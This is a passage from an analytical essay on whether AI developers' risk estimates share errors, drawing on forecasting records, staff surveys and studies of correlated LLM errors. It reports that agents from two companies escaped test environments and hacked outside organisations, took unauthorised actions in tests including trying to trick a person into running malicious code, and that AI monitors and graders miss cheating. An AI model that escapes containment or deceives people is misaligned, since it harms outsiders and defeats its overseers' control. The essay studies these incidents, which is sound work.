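Testers can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an AI monitor to search records of what models did, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Two developers whose monitors miss different cases would get different results for that reason alone.

### An upper limit, not a range

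The best available upper limit on private noise among developers is the Delphi study's standard deviation of 2.3 in log-odds. The true figure is probably lower, because 2.3 includes differences in how experts understood the question, and because people who choose to build AI are likely to hold more similar views than experts in general. In the earlier selection example with a true value of −1, entry into the industry reduced the standard deviation of errors from 1 to 0.45. The same proportional reduction would lower 2.3 to about 1.0, but nobody has measured how strong this selection is.

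The evidence does not set a useful lower limit on private noise. The tests show that private noise exists, since people examining the same model can get different results, but they don't show how much of it remains when a company combines many tests before making a decision. The closeness of Amodei's and Musk's figures can't show this either.

The earlier example of a release with a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 100 shows how much this uncertainty matters. Developers go ahead if they put the chance of disaster below 1%. For five developers with no shared bias and independent normal errors in log-odds, the table shows the chance that at least one goes ahead when the true chance of disaster is 2% or 10%.

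| Private noise in log-odds | Basis | True chance 2% | True chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Amodei's and Musk's figures | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 0.7 | Matches the running example | 58% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | Delphi experts, reduced for selection | 75% | 4% |
| 2.3 | Delphi experts | 91% | 55% |

Private noise of 0.7 or more makes a mistaken release likely when the system is mildly harmful. When the system has a 10% chance of causing disaster, ten times the risk the developers' own rule allows, a group of five would release it almost never at the lower limit of private noise and more than half the time at the upper limit.

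## Evidence on shared bias: whether developers err in the same direction

Differences between developers' estimates don't reveal a bias they all share, so evidence for it has to come from questions with known answers. The most plentiful evidence of this kind comes from forecasts of how fast AI would improve, but these cover only part of what a developer has to judge before a release.

### Forecasts of AI progress

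Almost everyone who forecast AI progress in the last two years expected too little. Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only by a little. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

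| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
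| AI solves a major open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most other forecasters on the first two measures, so the typical forecast was too low by even more. But most people correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his own forecasting errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone looking at the same charts could have made both mistakes, so they are plausible sources of shared error. He had corrected both by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

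The Forecasting Research Institute found an error in the same direction in a tournament it held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Four of these are about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual result.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
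|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved in general, so the results are strong evidence that forecasters shared an error about AI, but amount to little more than one observation of such an error. Much of Todd's list depends on the same trend.

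Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

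### Were the developers too optimistic?

Most of the field underestimated AI progress. If Todd is right that the leaders of the top AI companies slightly overestimated it, an analyst who used experts' errors to estimate the developers' bias would get the direction wrong.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled forecasts as missed. Three of those four came from heads of AI companies, and all three predicted faster progress than occurred. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

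The list is weak evidence of a lasting bias. The site logs the "loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions tend to be bold. Its grading can also hide errors in the other direction. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date fails only if the date was too early. If the event happens years before that date, the forecast was far too late, but the site would still record a hit.

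*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, allows a fairer test because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted. With data up to July 2026, they raised this to about 75%, which means a year's predicted progress took about 16 months. Some of their predictions were still too low. According to Todd, they expected the largest AI company to be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

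Even if all developers expect progress too soon, they may not overestimate the value of releasing a system. An error about capabilities affects both the expected gain and the expected harm, so it can raise or lower their estimate of that value. A developer that expects powerful systems too soon may also start preparing for their dangers earlier.

Tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term dangers. The most accurate quarter didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest, so a good record on short-term questions wouldn't show which developer judges catastrophic risk best.

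### A common outlook inside one company

Surveys can show whether people at a developer think alike. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 and 10,980.

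The average employee is about 1.6 standard deviations more confident in such a discovery than the average adult, if confidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. More than half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. Only 5% of US workers thought so about their own work, though the two groups do different jobs.

It is too early to call this shared outlook a shared error, because 2030 hasn't arrived. If AI does make such a discovery by then, most of the staff will have been right, and their agreement will have reflected knowledge. They have some advantages in judging. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Some of this gap may come from real experience of what AI can do, and some may come from selection, since people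 who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company. The record of recent forecasts is another reason to take the staff seriously, because the public has so far been among the groups that underestimated progress most.

Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and that this link was very similar in the two groups. The staff therefore seem to differ from the public more in what they expect AI to be able to do than in how they think those abilities would affect jobs. If the same were true of catastrophic risk, a shared bias at a developer would come mainly from its view of capabilities, which outsiders can check sooner than its view of the consequences. Applying the finding to catastrophic risk is a guess, because the published findings concern jobs and productivity.

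The survey also covers only one developer. It can show that Anthropic's staff share an outlook, but an error they all make could still be private to Anthropic in a comparison of five developers. Someone would have to ask staff at the other four the same questions to learn whether the error is shared more widely.

### When two developers' agents got out

Judgments about safety are harder to score than judgments about progress, but accidents show whether some of them were right. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic made a similar disclosure a week later (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). The European Commission has asked both companies for explanations. It could open formal investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales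 (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

Given the legal exposure, it is unlikely that either company ran the tests expecting its agents to break into outsiders' systems. Both probably overestimated their containment, which is an error in the dangerous direction. It is less clear whether they made the same error.

It is a serious possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents by coincidence. Suppose that each of five developers has a 15.9% chance of overrating its containment badly enough to cause an incident, as with a system worth −1 in the running example. If we had picked OpenAI and Anthropic in advance, both would have failed 2.5% of the time with independent errors and about 6% of the time at ρ = 0.5, so seeing both fail would be evidence of a shared error. But we picked them because they reported incidents, so the relevant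 figure is the chance that at least two of the five fail. That chance is 18% with independent errors, 21% at ρ = 0.5 and 16% if all five make the same error. We can therefore learn almost nothing about ρ from knowing only that at least two failed.

The timing of the disclosures adds little evidence of shared bias. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, or made it easier to admit what it had already found. Either would link the disclosures even if the underlying mistakes were unrelated.

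The companies also use similar technology. Days after Anthropic's disclosure, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that UK AISI had seen agents from both companies take unauthorised actions in tests, including one that tried to trick a person into running malicious code. If agents built in similar ways tend to overstep their limits, both companies faced the same danger. This danger lowers the true value V of going ahead for both, but it creates a shared bias only if both underestimated it.

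Common technology and shared misjudgment can therefore both help explain the accidents. Two companies that train similar agents and test them with similar methods may miss the same tendency. Or both may have known about the tendency but made different mistakes, such as one misconfiguring a network and the other overlooking a permission. Those mistakes would be private noise even though they led to similar accidents.

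The companies' own predictions from before the tests would help separate these explanations. If both had put the chance of an escape at 1 in 10,000, two escapes would be strong evidence of shared overconfidence. If both had put it at 5% and run dozens of tests, an escape would be roughly what they should have expected, and their mistake would be accepting the risk. Their reasons would also help, since two companies that trusted the same kind of barrier for the same reason shared an error, while two that trusted different barriers probably did not.

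### Where developers may have been too cautious

Developers also strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and later evidence raises the possibility that they had overrated that danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

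A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If half of the novices had AI help and 10% of the others completed the tasks, AI help would have to raise that rate to about 27% to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would probably have missed an increase from 10% to 15%, but 50% more people succeeding would matter a great deal if the tasks were steps towards a weapon. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist.

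Even if the models gave no help, the developers may not have erred, because a developer can add safeguards without believing that disaster is likely. Anthropic described the stricter safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, since it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them but couldn't rule this out. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it treated its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk that July.

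A careful developer could reach this decision without overrating the danger. Suppose a safeguard reduces usefulness by 0.1 and halves the chance of a disaster with a loss of 100 on the same scale. The safeguard is worth adding if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A developer that put the chance at 0.5% would add it, and would still expect to find little or nothing in a trial with novices.

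The safeguards are therefore weak evidence of a pessimistic bias. They would be stronger evidence if the developers had predicted a large effect in trials like this one. They do show that developers can lean towards caution together, whether because they share an estimate or because they apply similar rules when they are unsure. Taken alone, the escaped agents would indicate a shared optimistic bias, while the biology safeguards might indicate a pessimistic one. A shared error that is optimistic about some dangers and pessimistic about others would fit both cases better than a fixed offset, but two ambiguous cases are too few to establish this.

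### Errors that AI models share

Developers may also share errors through AI models, if they use them to grade safety tests, search records for misbehaviour or forecast risks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

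| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, the results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or basic design mattered more than accuracy. Two apparently unrelated Helm models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, so a developer that consulted both could mistake what was in effect one opinion for two independent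 ones.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it failed to recognise right answers that it would not have given itself. If a safety grader behaves the same way, it will pass the failures that it would also have made.

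A simulated labour market in the same study resembles the unilateralist's curse, because an applicant needs only one favourable firm to get an interview. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. The firms' similar judgments made a given applicant less likely to get any interview, just as correlated errors make it less likely that at least one developer will approve a harmful system. But some of the agreement was justified, because some applicants were a poor fit.

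The 60% can't serve as an estimate of ρ. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, so unlike Kohli's correlations, it doesn't show how often the models err together. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so two models could independently choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Later work suggests that models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

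Forecasting is closer to what a developer does when it estimates risk. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but removing the 27% of questions where this seemed likely left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

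This figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters on the same question always have the same outcome subtracted, and this alone makes their errors move together. Suppose that 30% of events happen and two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

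0.21 / (0.21 + 0.0625) = 0.77

These two forecasters share no information or opinions, but they match Spiro's result. Spiro contrasts the models with people, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. The effect of such a bias on a developer's risk estimate would depend on how the developer worded the question. A model that overestimates the chance of "yes" will overestimate the danger if asked whether a system will cause a disaster, and underestimate it if asked whether the safeguards will hold. Asking both questions would expose the bias, since the two answers should be consistent.

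Shared errors among models affect developers only if developers adopt them. Spiro looked for this kind of influence among human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and the forecasters had little reason to defer to models that were much less accurate than they were (the best model had a Brier score of 0.161, against 0.084 for the human forecasts). A developer that lets a model grade thousands of test results has no comparable human judgments to use instead.

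Using AI models could still make harmful releases less likely if the models' estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Suppose that five developers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and each averages its own estimate with that of a different, equally accurate AI model. If the models' errors correlate with one another at 0.6, but not with the developers' errors, the chance that at least one developer releases a system worth −1 falls from 57.8% to about 28%. Averaging reduces each developer's total error even though the models share much of their error. If the models also overrate every system by 1, the chance rises to about 63%, which is higher than if the developers had ignored the models.
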